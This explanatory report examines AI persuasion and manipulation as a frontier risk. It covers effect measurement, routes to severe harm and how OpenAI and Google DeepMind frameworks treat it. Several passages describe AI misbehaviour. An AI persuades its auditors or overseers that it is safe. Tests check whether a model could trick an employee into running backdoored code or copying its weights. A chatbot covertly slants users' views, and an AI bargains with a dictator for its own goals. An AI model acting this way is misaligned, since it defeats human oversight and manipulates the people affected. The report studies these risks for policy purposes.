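# Individualised Persuasion by AI as a Frontier Risk: Why Developers List It, How It Is Measured and What the Evidence Shows

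## What individualised persuasion and frontier safety frameworks are

Individualised persuasion by AI is the use of an AI system to change what a particular person believes or does, through a message or conversation tailored to them. The system is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The person may welcome the persuasion, as when someone wants an app to keep them to an exercise plan, but it may also be used for fraud or election interference.

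Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, have published documents generally called frontier safety frameworks. These set out which severe risks the companies test for and what they do when a model becomes dangerous. They most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists persuasion or manipulation as a covered risk for only two companies, Google DeepMind and Nvidia.

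### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

A doctor who wants a patient to start a course of tablets could use persuasion, manipulation or coercion. She persuades him with reasons if she goes through the trial results with him until he agrees that the tablets are worth taking. She manipulates him if she lets him see how upset she will be if he refuses, so that he gives in to stay on good terms with her. She coerces him if she threatens to have him locked up unless he takes them. The manipulation example comes from a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes it as an example of manipulation by pressure, in which the patient could refuse but would find it awkward.

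Writers on AI mostly use "persuasion" as a broad term that includes manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) applies it to any influence on belief or action that a person can in theory resist. This covers both rational persuasion, which uses facts and sound argument, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents the facts, but not coercion. In an older scheme from bioethics, described in *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012), "persuasion" tends to mean only the fair kind, and manipulation is everything between rational persuasion and coercion. Under the broader definition, a model found to be highly persuasive may or may not have argued honestly.

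Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the main attempts into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and finds counterexamples to each. A teenager who nags for a new phone deceives nobody, yet most people would call nagging manipulative. A surgeon who speaks of a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate tells the truth, but some evidence suggests that patients are then more likely to choose the operation. People disagree about whether this is manipulation. Researchers who count manipulative passages in a chatbot's transcripts will therefore get different totals depending on which definition they use.

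Influence can also combine a good method with a bad result, or the reverse. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a Google DeepMind announcement, contrasts a model that gives someone facts for a good health decision with one that uses fear to push them into a bad one. These cases are easy because the method and the result match. El-Sayed and colleagues add harder cases, in which an honest adviser may persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient, or a fitness coach may cite sound evidence and shame a client's body in the same session.

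*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates two harms. Process harm is the wrong done by using a manipulative method, whether or not it works, and is measured by propensity, which is how often a model attempts manipulation. Outcome harm occurs only if the person changes their mind or behaviour to their own detriment, and is measured by efficacy, which is how far the model's attempts change people. Efficacy does not isolate manipulation, because a participant who changes their mind after a chat may have responded to a good argument, a trick or a mixture. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" to acknowledge this.

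### Four degrees of tailoring

Suppose a campaign wants a city's residents to support a new tram line. With no tailoring at all, it sends everybody the same leaflet.

Microtargeting tailors messages using recorded traits such as age, party or district. For example, a campaign might send pensioners a leaflet about step-free access and students one about night services. The campaign knows nothing else about each person, so two pensioners with opposite worries receive the same leaflet.

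A system can also infer a profile from someone's past chats with an assistant, or from their purchases and posts. It might conclude that a resident is short of money and distrusts the city council, and build its case around that. It can infer passing states of mind as well as stable traits. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) cites journalists' findings that Facebook allowed advertisers to target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless".

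The remaining degree needs no data in advance, because the chatbot adjusts to what the person says during the conversation. A resident tells a chatbot that the tram would take away the parking outside her shop, and the next reply is about parking. She objects that the city always breaks its promises, and the chatbot turns to guarantees. El-Sayed and colleagues give this live adjustment as one reason generative AI carries a new kind of risk. They also point to long interactions, in which influence can build up in steps too small to notice, and to the large number of conversations that no human reviews.

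The degrees can be combined, since a chatbot with a profile still adjusts to what the person says. Every live conversation contains some adjustment, including those that researchers label "non-personalised". In chatbot studies, "without personalisation" usually means only that the chatbot had no profile of the person. If it persuades equally well with and without a profile, the profile added little, but this result doesn't show how much answering each person's own objections helped. To measure that, researchers would have to compare a conversation with a fixed text, and the two would also differ in length and in the experience of being answered. Studies of personalisation have reached conflicting results, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that differing definitions are part of the reason.

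### How a frontier safety framework works

A framework starts from a threat model, which describes who does what, how the AI helps and what severe harm follows. In one standard threat model, a person with basic scientific training uses detailed help from a chatbot to make a known biological weapon.

The developer then works out the minimum capabilities a model would need to make the route realistic, and sets these as a capability threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls this threshold a Critical Capability Level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a High threshold for capabilities that significantly increase existing dangers and a Critical threshold for capabilities that create unprecedented ones.

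Google tests its models with what it calls early warning evaluations, and sets an alert threshold slightly below the Critical Capability Level so that a model does not cross that level between two rounds of tests. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a model that passes them has not necessarily reached it. Users may also find ways to get more out of a model than the testers did, so OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

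If a model reaches a threshold, the developer applies safeguards. Some protect against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Others limit misuse after release. These include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring conversations and closing accounts.

The last step is to decide whether to release the model, based on the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. At a Critical Capability Level, Google requires a "safety case", an argument that others can assess for why the remaining risk is acceptable. This decision involves considerable judgement. For instance, Google may take into account that a rival's public model has the same capability and weaker safeguards, which means its own release adds less risk. That is reasonable for one company, but less reassuring if every company does it.

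OpenAI followed this sequence in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had critical capabilities for cyberattacks. After more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and needed stronger safeguards. In mid-August, between these two announcements, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework.

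### What "severe" means, and why persuasion fits it badly

Frameworks leave most harms to a company's ordinary rules and reserve their procedures for severe ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines severe harm to include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI (2026) published the document in May to show how its practices correspond to new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its Preparedness Framework has a much higher threshold of thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

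A biological attack or a power grid failure fits these terms fairly easily. Persuasion is harder to place, partly because of the words "single incident". If a model helped criminals cheat a million people out of $1,000 each, the losses would total $1 billion, but it is unclear whether that would be one incident or a million. An election swung by deceit might do lasting damage without causing any deaths or measurable financial loss. Persuasion also leads to harm only through a person who decides to act, usually under other influences as well, so it is difficult to establish how much the model contributed.

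Another difficulty is that opinions mostly shift gradually and other people can argue back. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a risk gets the closest tracking only if its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy and tests can measure the capability behind it. Google does list harmful manipulation, but argues against costlier security because the harm has a "lower velocity" and social defences may be possible. Ethics also limits measurement. Testers can have a model break into a computer set up for the purpose, but Akbulut and colleagues note that researchers cannot defensibly cause real harm to volunteers. Researchers therefore have to measure small, safe changes and reason from those to dangerous ones.

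In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. Its 2026 governance document covers persuasion again under the name "harmful manipulation", which Google DeepMind and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also use. The document sets no graded thresholds for this risk, and in it OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing before release. These decisions do not establish how large the danger is. A slow harm spread over millions of people can be great and still fall outside a definition written with explosions and epidemics in mind.

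### How to read the size of an effect

In most persuasion experiments, participants first rate how far they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign them to groups, one of which talks to an AI that argues for the statement. Afterwards, everyone rates their agreement again.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot probably differ from people who do not. It makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them that is larger than chance would produce comes from the treatment. A control group is needed because people's answers can change without the treatment, for example when they reconsider or guess what the researchers hope to see. In an active control, participants have the same kind of conversation on an unrelated topic, so the comparison also excludes any effect of simply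 chatting with an AI.

Two studies can report different numbers for the same persuasive power if their control groups do different things. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group turned over information cards that also favoured one side. The gap between the groups therefore measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, and is probably smaller than the gap between a conversation and nothing.

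In an invented example, the treated group's average rises from 40 to 52, while the control group's rises from 40 to 41. The effect is the difference between the two rises, 12 − 1 = 11 percentage points (pp). Reporting 12 would overstate the AI's effect by including the 1-point rise that happened without it.

An average shift of 11 points on the scale measures how far opinions moved, not the percentage of people who changed sides. If everyone had moved from 20 to 31, they would all still be opposed. The average also doesn't show whether everyone moved a little or a few people moved a long way, and those few might matter more for severe harm. Some studies instead report shares of people, such as the percentage who sign a petition. A rise from 40% to 51% is also 11 pp, so it helps to check which measure a study uses.

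Scales differ between studies, so researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If the SD in the example is 25 points, the effect is 11 ÷ 25 = 0.44 SD. On a seven-point scale with an SD of 1.5, a shift of 0.66 points would also be 0.44 SD. A drawback is that the same shift produces a larger result among people who mostly agree with each other. If their SD were 10 points, the 11-point shift would be 1.1 SD.

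Odds ratios are the measure readers most often misread. The odds of agreement are the share of people who agree divided by the share who don't, so if 40% agree with a statement, the odds are 40 ÷ 60, or about 0.67. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another, and a ratio of 1.8 means the odds are 80% higher. Multiplying 0.67 by 1.8 gives odds of about 1.2, which correspond to a share of 1.2 ÷ 2.2, or 54.5%. In this example, an 80% rise in the odds is a rise of 14.5 percentage points in agreement.

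The same 80% rise in the odds produces different changes depending on where people start:

| Share agreeing before | Odds before | Odds × 1.8 | Share agreeing after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 8.7% | 3.7 pp |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.45 | 31.0% | 11.0 pp |
| 40% | 0.67 | 1.20 | 54.5% | 14.5 pp |
| 90% | 9.00 | 16.20 | 94.2% | 4.2 pp |

The rise is at most about 15 percentage points, whatever the starting level of agreement. A true rise of 80 points, say from 10% agreement to 90%, would take the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, an odds ratio of 81.

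## How persuasive AI could cause severe harm, and the case against

Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, set out the worry about persuasive AI in *Risks from AI persuasion* in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Barnes noted that canvassers and adverts hardly change anyone's politics, while friends and partners probably change people's views much more, and attributed the difference to the time people spend together. A company could use a chatbot to give every voter a charming, opinionated companion, which no campaign can do with human staff. AI could then greatly influence opinion without being more persuasive than a person.

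Barnes imagined two such products. One is a companion designed for a particular person, who after some months is as open to its opinions as they would be to a charismatic partner's. The other is an assistant so reliable on everyday matters that its user also trusts it on questions they can't check, and lets it filter their news. Barnes gave each a 30% chance of being technically possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans, but called the estimates "very made-up numbers".

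Barnes feared ideological lock-in. Movements that press their beliefs on others already tend to grow, but they lose members and their message changes as it spreads. Persuasive AI could keep people loyal, and people who feared a rival group's AI would listen only to their own group's. Society might split into camps that cannot cooperate, or settle into lasting authoritarian rule.

In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) suggested that an AI might be more persuasive than a human because it can draft many replies, pick the one most likely to work, and deal with difficult people without tiring. They also listed weaknesses, including an AI's lack of body language, its lack of first-hand experience of things it recommends, such as restaurants, and many people's distrust of new technology.

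In October of that year Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post reproduced on the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* page that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed people in general intelligence. Barnes had already given a reason to expect persuasion to come first. Persuasive conversations are short, and a developer can ask people afterwards what they think, so training examples are easy to collect. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys 30 million ten-minute chats.

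The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review for policymakers, covers a wider range of harms, from scams and extremist propaganda to emotional dependence on chatbots and a general loss of trust in information. It found little systematic evidence that manipulation by AI is widespread so far, or that it works better than manipulation by people.

These and later writings describe five main routes to severe harm. The routes differ in who does the persuading and how much it matters that the AI adapts to the person.

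### Talking to millions of voters

A political party or foreign government could instruct a model to argue for its side in an election, have it talk with voters through text messages, social media or a companion app, and persuade enough of them to change the result.

Suppose ten million people vote and one side is a percentage point behind. To win, it needs to convert just over 50,000 of the other side's voters. If each conversation lasts ten minutes and one in twenty succeeds, that takes about a million conversations, or a week of full-time work for some 4,200 canvassers. With enough computing power, a model could hold them all in an evening. Burtell and Woodside worry about this speed as much as the cost, because opinion could change across a country before its institutions could respond.

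Tailoring matters here if voters have different objections and will change their minds only once someone answers theirs. Other methods need only a large volume of messages. Burtell and Woodside describe one called "astroturfing", in which fake supporters make an opinion look popular so that others conform to it. Barnes cites an estimate that paid party workers write about 500 million Chinese social media posts. A model could write such posts without any information about the readers.

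The last step, from winning an election to causing severe harm, is a large one. The winner would have to do something that the loser would not have done, such as start a war or abolish later elections.

### Persuading a few powerful people

Persuading one person can be enough to cause severe harm if that person commands others. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that in governments and companies with a strong hierarchy, whoever influences the leader also influences everyone below. It gives the example of an AI offering a dictator technological or political advantages in exchange for help with the AI's goals. An intelligence service could similarly use an AI to influence a foreign minister or a general.

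The persuader would study the target, make contact, perhaps under a false identity, and learn over weeks which arguments or flattery work. It might also find material for blackmail and move from persuasion to coercion.

In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) adds that a persuader can change what people expect others to do. A general who would never start a coup might join one that all the other generals seemed to support. If an AI separately convinced each general that the others had agreed, the claim could become true.

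This route depends almost entirely on tailoring, since ten thousand messages to a general achieve nothing if none of them suits him. It also demands the most skill. Lobbyists and diplomats already try to persuade such people, so an AI that is only better than the average person would add little. Linch accordingly counts an AI's persuasion as superhuman only if it is substantially better at politics than Bill Clinton, or at diplomacy than Zhou Enlai. But once persuaded, the target can order the harmful act directly. Researchers are unlikely to recruit many people in such positions for experiments, so the evidence on this route will probably stay indirect.

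### Fraud and social engineering

Fraudsters choose a target, win the person's trust and then ask for money or a password. According to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the number of people they can employ to do this has limited them. A model can keep up thousands of fake romances at once, far more than a human fraudster can.

That kind of fraud works because it is tailored, and so do emails written for one recipient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces an email that a model wrote from a profile of its target, praising the person's recent paper and inviting them to join a research project in the same field. Cruder scams rely on reaching many people. If criminals send the same message to 100 million people and one in 10,000 falls for it, they have 10,000 victims. The average effect of that message, measured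 in an experiment, would be close to zero.

Fraud can cause severe harm in two ways. Many small losses may add up, though it is unclear whether they should count as one incident. Or attackers may trick a single employee of, say, an electricity company into letting them into its network. The severe harm then comes from the cyberattack, which frontier safety frameworks usually cover already.

### The chatbot's owner, or the chatbot itself

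In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or sinus treatments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) use the episode to illustrate how a company could influence users more subtly. It could change its chatbot's standing instructions or training to favour certain sources and arguments, and users might not notice.

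A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience, because millions of people use the chatbot to ask questions. They are used to it, and it may store what they said in earlier conversations. It could use that information to tailor its arguments to each user, but the same slight slant for everyone might be enough. Severe harm would follow if the company, or a government that pressured it, used this influence to gain power that voters could not take back.

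Velez and colleagues see two obstacles to covert political persuasion by chatbots. Users rarely raise any given political topic, and a chatbot that brings it up unprompted risks detection. A covert slant must also show up in the chatbot's answers, so outsiders can look for it by asking the same questions over time. This test works better for a slant applied to everyone than for one that appears only in conversations with certain users, which an auditor may never see.

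Persuasive AI might also cause harm without anyone intending it. In a 2025 episode of Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman described a world in which everyone talks to one model, which learns from them and subtly convinces them of something. He found this scarier than deliberate misuse or a hostile AI. The host, economist Tyler Cowen, replied that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade.

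Finally, an AI system might have goals that its developers did not intend, and use persuasion on the people who oversee it. If it answered each auditor's doubts well enough to seem safe, the auditors might leave a dangerous system in operation.

### A long record of small effects

Plenty of evidence from political science supports Cowen's view. Kalla and Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as home visits and phone calls, and concluded that the best estimate of its effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments on political adverts, which moved people's ratings of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effects were similarly small whatever the message and whoever received it. This weakens the case for microtargeting, which helps only if some messages work much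 better on some people than on others.

In a common account that goes back to the political scientist John Zaller, people must receive a message and then accept it to be persuaded. If one voter in 20 hears a campaign's argument and one in ten of those accepts it, the campaign has persuaded one voter in 200. The voters most likely to receive political messages tend to be the most engaged, and their minds are the hardest to change. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies both steps to AI.

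Barnes argued more generally that there shouldn't be many easy ways to control people, because our ancestors would have gained from resisting manipulation as well as from manipulating others. MKUltra, the CIA's research into mind control, had little success. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) adds that advertisers, campaigners and governments have been refining persuasion for a long time. If AI cannot improve on their best messages, it may change very little.

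But the evidence from campaigns mostly concerns adverts and short visits from strangers. We can't infer much from it about months of conversation with a trusted assistant, which is what worried Barnes. It also doesn't cover fraud, where criminals can profit even if very few attempts succeed. And as Velez and colleagues point out, even a small effect could decide a close election.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also argues that human experience may be a poor guide to what AI can do, since AI systems found strategies in the board game Go that the best players had never imagined. The comparison with persuasion is weaker than it looks, because a Go program can play itself millions of times, with a clear winner each time. A developer can find out what people say just after a chat, but as Barnes notes, it is harder to learn whether they really believe it and will act on it later.

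### Attention and rival persuaders

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, accepts that chatbots are persuasive, but he considers this the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the hard part. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. That would be a useful saving for a campaign, but far smaller than the fall in the cost of writing the messages.

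This is a strong objection to the first route, in which an outsider has to find a million willing listeners. It is weaker when a company runs a chatbot that people already use every day, although those people may rarely ask about politics. An intelligence service with a few targets can afford to spend heavily on reaching each one.

Persuaders also face opponents, so if both parties in an election use the same model, much of the effect may cancel out. Cheap persuasion could even help small charities and local activists against richer rivals. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this benefit but see two ways it could fail. The best systems may go to whoever can pay most, and even with equal access, the company that supplies the model can decide which positions it will argue for. Opposing messages also don't help a scam victim who hears only from the scammer, and they would lose their effect on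 the public if, as Barnes feared, people came to trust only their own side's AI.

### Whether the harm can be undone

People can argue against a false belief and often vote out a bad government, whereas a pathogen spreads whatever people believe about it. OpenAI took a related view when it dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, saying that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

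In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that a framework can reasonably leave out harms that people can deal with once they start, but denies that persuasion will remain one of them. He argues that OpenAI has prepared for a "mundane and reversible" problem, while the future one may be neither. People might be unable to stop the harm because the AI had persuaded them not to. A sufficiently persuasive model could also convince them, and perhaps other AI systems, that it wasn't dangerously persuasive.

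Mowshowitz has in mind models much more persuasive than today's, whereas Simon's doubts concern "the foreseeable future", so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A chatbot that shifts the average person's view of a tax policy by a few points cannot persuade a whole society to overlook it. But Mowshowitz has a good point about timing, because a developer that starts testing only once a much more persuasive model exists may be too late.

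Two further replies don't require superhuman ability. People can act on a belief before they lose it, and by the time they change their minds, a bank may be unable to recover their money or an army may already have marched. Barnes also pointed out that an AI can keep someone persuaded through repeated conversations, as long as they trust it enough to come back before the effect wears off.

People who worry about persuasion differ on how much it matters. Barnes thought the threat was perhaps ten times smaller than that of AI systems seeking power against human wishes. Linch ranks it among the most important dangers but concedes that it has mostly not affected the real world so far. Linch observes that AI use in persuasion-heavy industries is about normal for office work. If AI already did much of the work in those industries at a professional level, Linch would expect something closer to its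 rapid spread in software engineering. In a note added before publication, Linch judged it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion would arrive before AI could fully automate AI research.

### Benefits, and a slower kind of harm

Persuasion can do people good: a chatbot might help someone stop smoking or talk them out of a conspiracy theory. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford finds hope in studies suggesting that models persuade best with facts and evidence. He also considers a pessimistic scenario in which each side looks for facts that suit it, makes them up if it can't find any, and finally tries to capture the institutions that produce facts.

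These benefits don't make a rigged election or a coup any less severe, but a rule meant to prevent such harms by making chatbots less persuasive may also make them worse tutors or health advisers. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest comparing AI with whatever it replaces. If a voter would otherwise have seen a misleading leaflet, a fairly accurate chatbot is an improvement.

Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, thinks AI is unlikely to decide elections soon but warns that it could steadily wear away trust in institutions. No single conversation would cause this loss of trust, and it would be hard to say when it had become severe.

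### The facts on which the dispute turns

Much of the disagreement is about matters that researchers can investigate, at least in part:

- **Skill.** Can AI out-persuade the best human persuaders, or only ordinary people? The route through powerful decision-makers depends on this most.
- **Growth.** Do newer models and special training keep making AI more persuasive, or is there a ceiling set by people's resistance?
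- **Tailoring.** How much does knowledge of the individual add to a conversation that already answers their objections? If it adds little, limits on personal data will not do much to reduce the risk.
- **Exposure.** How often do people have persuasive conversations with AI when nobody pays them to?
- **Duration and action.** How long do the effects last, and do people act on them? Fraud needs only a short effect, while an election campaign needs one that lasts until polling day.
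- **Repetition.** Does influence build up over months with the same chatbot, as Barnes expected?
- **Actual use.** Do criminals, governments and companies achieve more with AI than they did without it?
- **Defence.** Can outsiders detect covert steering, and do safeguards stop manipulation without also blocking useful advice?

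## What company frameworks and laws say about persuasion

In December 2023, OpenAI made persuasion one of four risks that could hold up the release of a model. It dropped the category in April 2025, then listed a narrower version in May 2026 in a document meant to satisfy regulators. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion.

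### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked risks in four categories, which were cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy (a model's ability to act and keep itself running on its own), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The persuasion category covered both fixed content, such as an article, and interactive content, such as a chat.

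OpenAI rated a model by the highest level of human persuasion it could reproduce cheaply and in bulk. The company reasoned that strong persuasion is normally rare because a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast takes a lot of human effort, whereas a model could produce anything up to its own level at almost no cost. The scale therefore ranks the quality of a single article or conversation, although much of the danger comes from how many a model can produce.

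| Level | What the model can produce | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Content about as persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are already very common and have little impact |
| Medium | Content about as persuasive as typical human work, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | It would be like hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce for campaigns, biased journalism or scams |
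| High | Content about as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Content that can get almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest | It would be a weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

Each model had two scores, one before safeguards and one after. OpenAI could release a model only if its score after safeguards was Medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that score was High or lower. The company could therefore release a model as persuasive as a random stranger, even though it expected such a model to affect politics. Even if a campaign used such a model to talk with a million voters, the model's score would have stayed within the permitted range.

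OpenAI also described what would happen if a newly trained model scored High. Its Preparedness team would report the score to an internal advisory group. If the group's chair accepted the evidence, the company would hold the model back until safeguards brought its score down to Medium. It would also tighten security against thieves, who would probably include foreign disinformation groups. OpenAI's leaders would make the final decision, and the board could overrule them. Outside auditors would then check the result, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

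The framework included a list of possible tests, with "X%" where the results would go. In one, participants would have a long-running conversation with a digital "friend", either a model or a real person, and researchers would compare the effects on their political beliefs. Other tests would measure actions, such as donating to charity, installing a browser extension or entering login details on a fake page. Some were aimed at people with access to something dangerous. They would test whether a model could get an OpenAI employee to run code with a hidden back door or copy the model's weights to a new location, and whether a biology laboratory would approve a subtly dangerous research proposal.

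These last tests are closer than the political ones to the threat of an AI persuading one well-placed person. But none of the tests compares a model with a country-wide change agent, so it is unclear what result would have moved a model from Medium to High. OpenAI acknowledged its levels were speculative and expected to refine them. It did not mention tailoring or personal data.

### Why OpenAI dropped the category

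The second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

There are five criteria, which OpenAI drew up partly under the influence of Meta's framework:

- **Plausible.** Someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable.** Tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
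- **Severe.** The harm would be large enough to meet the framework's definition of severe harm.
- **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with tools such as those available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI did not explain how each of its criteria applied to persuasion, although its note pointed to the definition of severe harm. That definition had hardly changed since 2023, when it required hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or the death or severe harm of "many individuals". In 2025 OpenAI replaced "many" with "thousands". Persuasion had fit the definition poorly from the start, because OpenAI's fear about a model at the High level was its effect on elections, which neither version mentions.

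Persuasion has a better claim to meet OpenAI's "net new" criterion, which allows for differences in scale and cost, because in 2021 nobody could hold a million separate conversations with voters for next to nothing. It is harder to argue that persuasion is "measurable", since researchers can't safely reproduce the worst outcomes, or that its harms are "instantaneous or irremediable", since opinions usually change slowly.

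OpenAI also explained in the same document that it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. A computer can mark a model's answers about virology, whereas a persuasion test normally needs human participants, and the conversations with a digital friend that OpenAI imagined in 2023 might take weeks. OpenAI did not give this as a reason for dropping persuasion, but a company that wants to test every new release quickly will find such a category hard to keep.

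OpenAI did not make persuasion a Research Category, its label for risks that don't meet all the criteria for tracking but deserve work now. For these risks, it commits to developing threat models and better tests, and to publishing summaries of its findings where feasible. The company moved nuclear and radiological weapons to this list when it stopped tracking them. It said it would still study how persuasive its models are and how people relate to them.

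Parts of the old category remain under other names. In 2023 OpenAI counted tests of deception and social engineering as persuasion tests. The 2025 version places them under two Research Categories. Social engineering comes under "long-range autonomy", a model's ability to carry out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Deception comes under "undermining safeguards". The framework therefore still partly covers an AI that tricks an employee into letting it into a network, but not one that persuades voters on behalf of a foreign government.

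OpenAI now addresses political persuasion mainly by prohibiting people from using its products to manipulate political views, campaign or lobby, and by investigating misuse, including influence operations. It also supports technical standards and state laws on content provenance, the recording of where content came from. Provenance records may help expose a forged video, but they add little if someone already knows they are talking to a chatbot.

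Usage rules also can't replace the protection against theft that the 2023 framework would have required OpenAI to provide if a model scored High for persuasion. Thieves can run a stolen model on their own computers without an OpenAI account, so OpenAI can't enforce its rules by closing an account. A leading model may still get similar protection because it has reached the High threshold for biology or cybersecurity, but its persuasiveness no longer affects that decision.

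### Reactions to the removal

Fortune (2025) reported two opposing reactions to the downgrade. Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI who founded an organisation offering tools against AI-manipulated content, thought it was a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". He also wondered whether OpenAI was simply pursuing revenue with little regard for society. An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to handle disinformation and other malicious persuasion through the company's terms of service, and added that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release.

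Both could be right about the facts, since models may become more persuasive while tests remain poor at predicting the harm. Etzioni's suspicion about revenue is harder to assess. Dropping the category removed one possible obstacle to a release, but OpenAI kept three others.

The anonymous researcher's point about testing is a good reason not to let a single persuasion score decide whether a model is released. It is a weaker reason to leave persuasion off the research list, because OpenAI created that list partly for risks it cannot yet measure rigorously. If testing is the problem, committing to develop better tests would seem to be the natural response.

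### Back on the list, but without a threshold

OpenAI listed persuasion again on 28 May 2026, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It wrote the framework to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. For the Code, the document serves as a public summary of how OpenAI assesses and reduces "systemic" risks and protects its models. The framework covers harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

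OpenAI's 2026 definition of harmful manipulation is narrower than its 2023 persuasion category, which did not distinguish honest persuasion from dishonest persuasion. The 2026 definition covers risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy. A model that persuades people with accurate evidence could therefore do very well in a persuasion experiment without showing any harmful manipulation.

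The EU Code's definition of harmful manipulation mentions personalised targeting. OpenAI's definition does not, and its examples are all campaigns to influence the public. Its general phrase about distorting behaviour could also cover an AI that manipulates a government minister over several weeks, but OpenAI gives no such example.

OpenAI sets no tiers for manipulation and does not list it among the risks whose severity and probability it currently estimates. It sets three tiers for each of the other risks, except nuclear and radiological weapons, which have none of their own. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because this is a new area of systemic risk. Novelty can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and still publishes them. The lowest describes a model that can complete complex tasks and behaves deceptively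 in narrow, heavily prompted situations. OpenAI could have written a similarly rough first tier for manipulation.

OpenAI's other reason is that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before release. This has some merit, because an influence operation depends on the people running it as well as on the model, and a company can learn about those people only once they start using its products. Monitoring can also show how often people attempt this kind of misuse.

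Monitoring is limited because OpenAI can see what the model wrote but usually not how it affected the reader. If a customer asks for fifty articles and posts them elsewhere under false names, OpenAI may never learn who read them or whether anyone changed their mind. Monitoring also starts only once the model is in use, so it doesn't protect the first people a new model manipulates unless the company notices in time.

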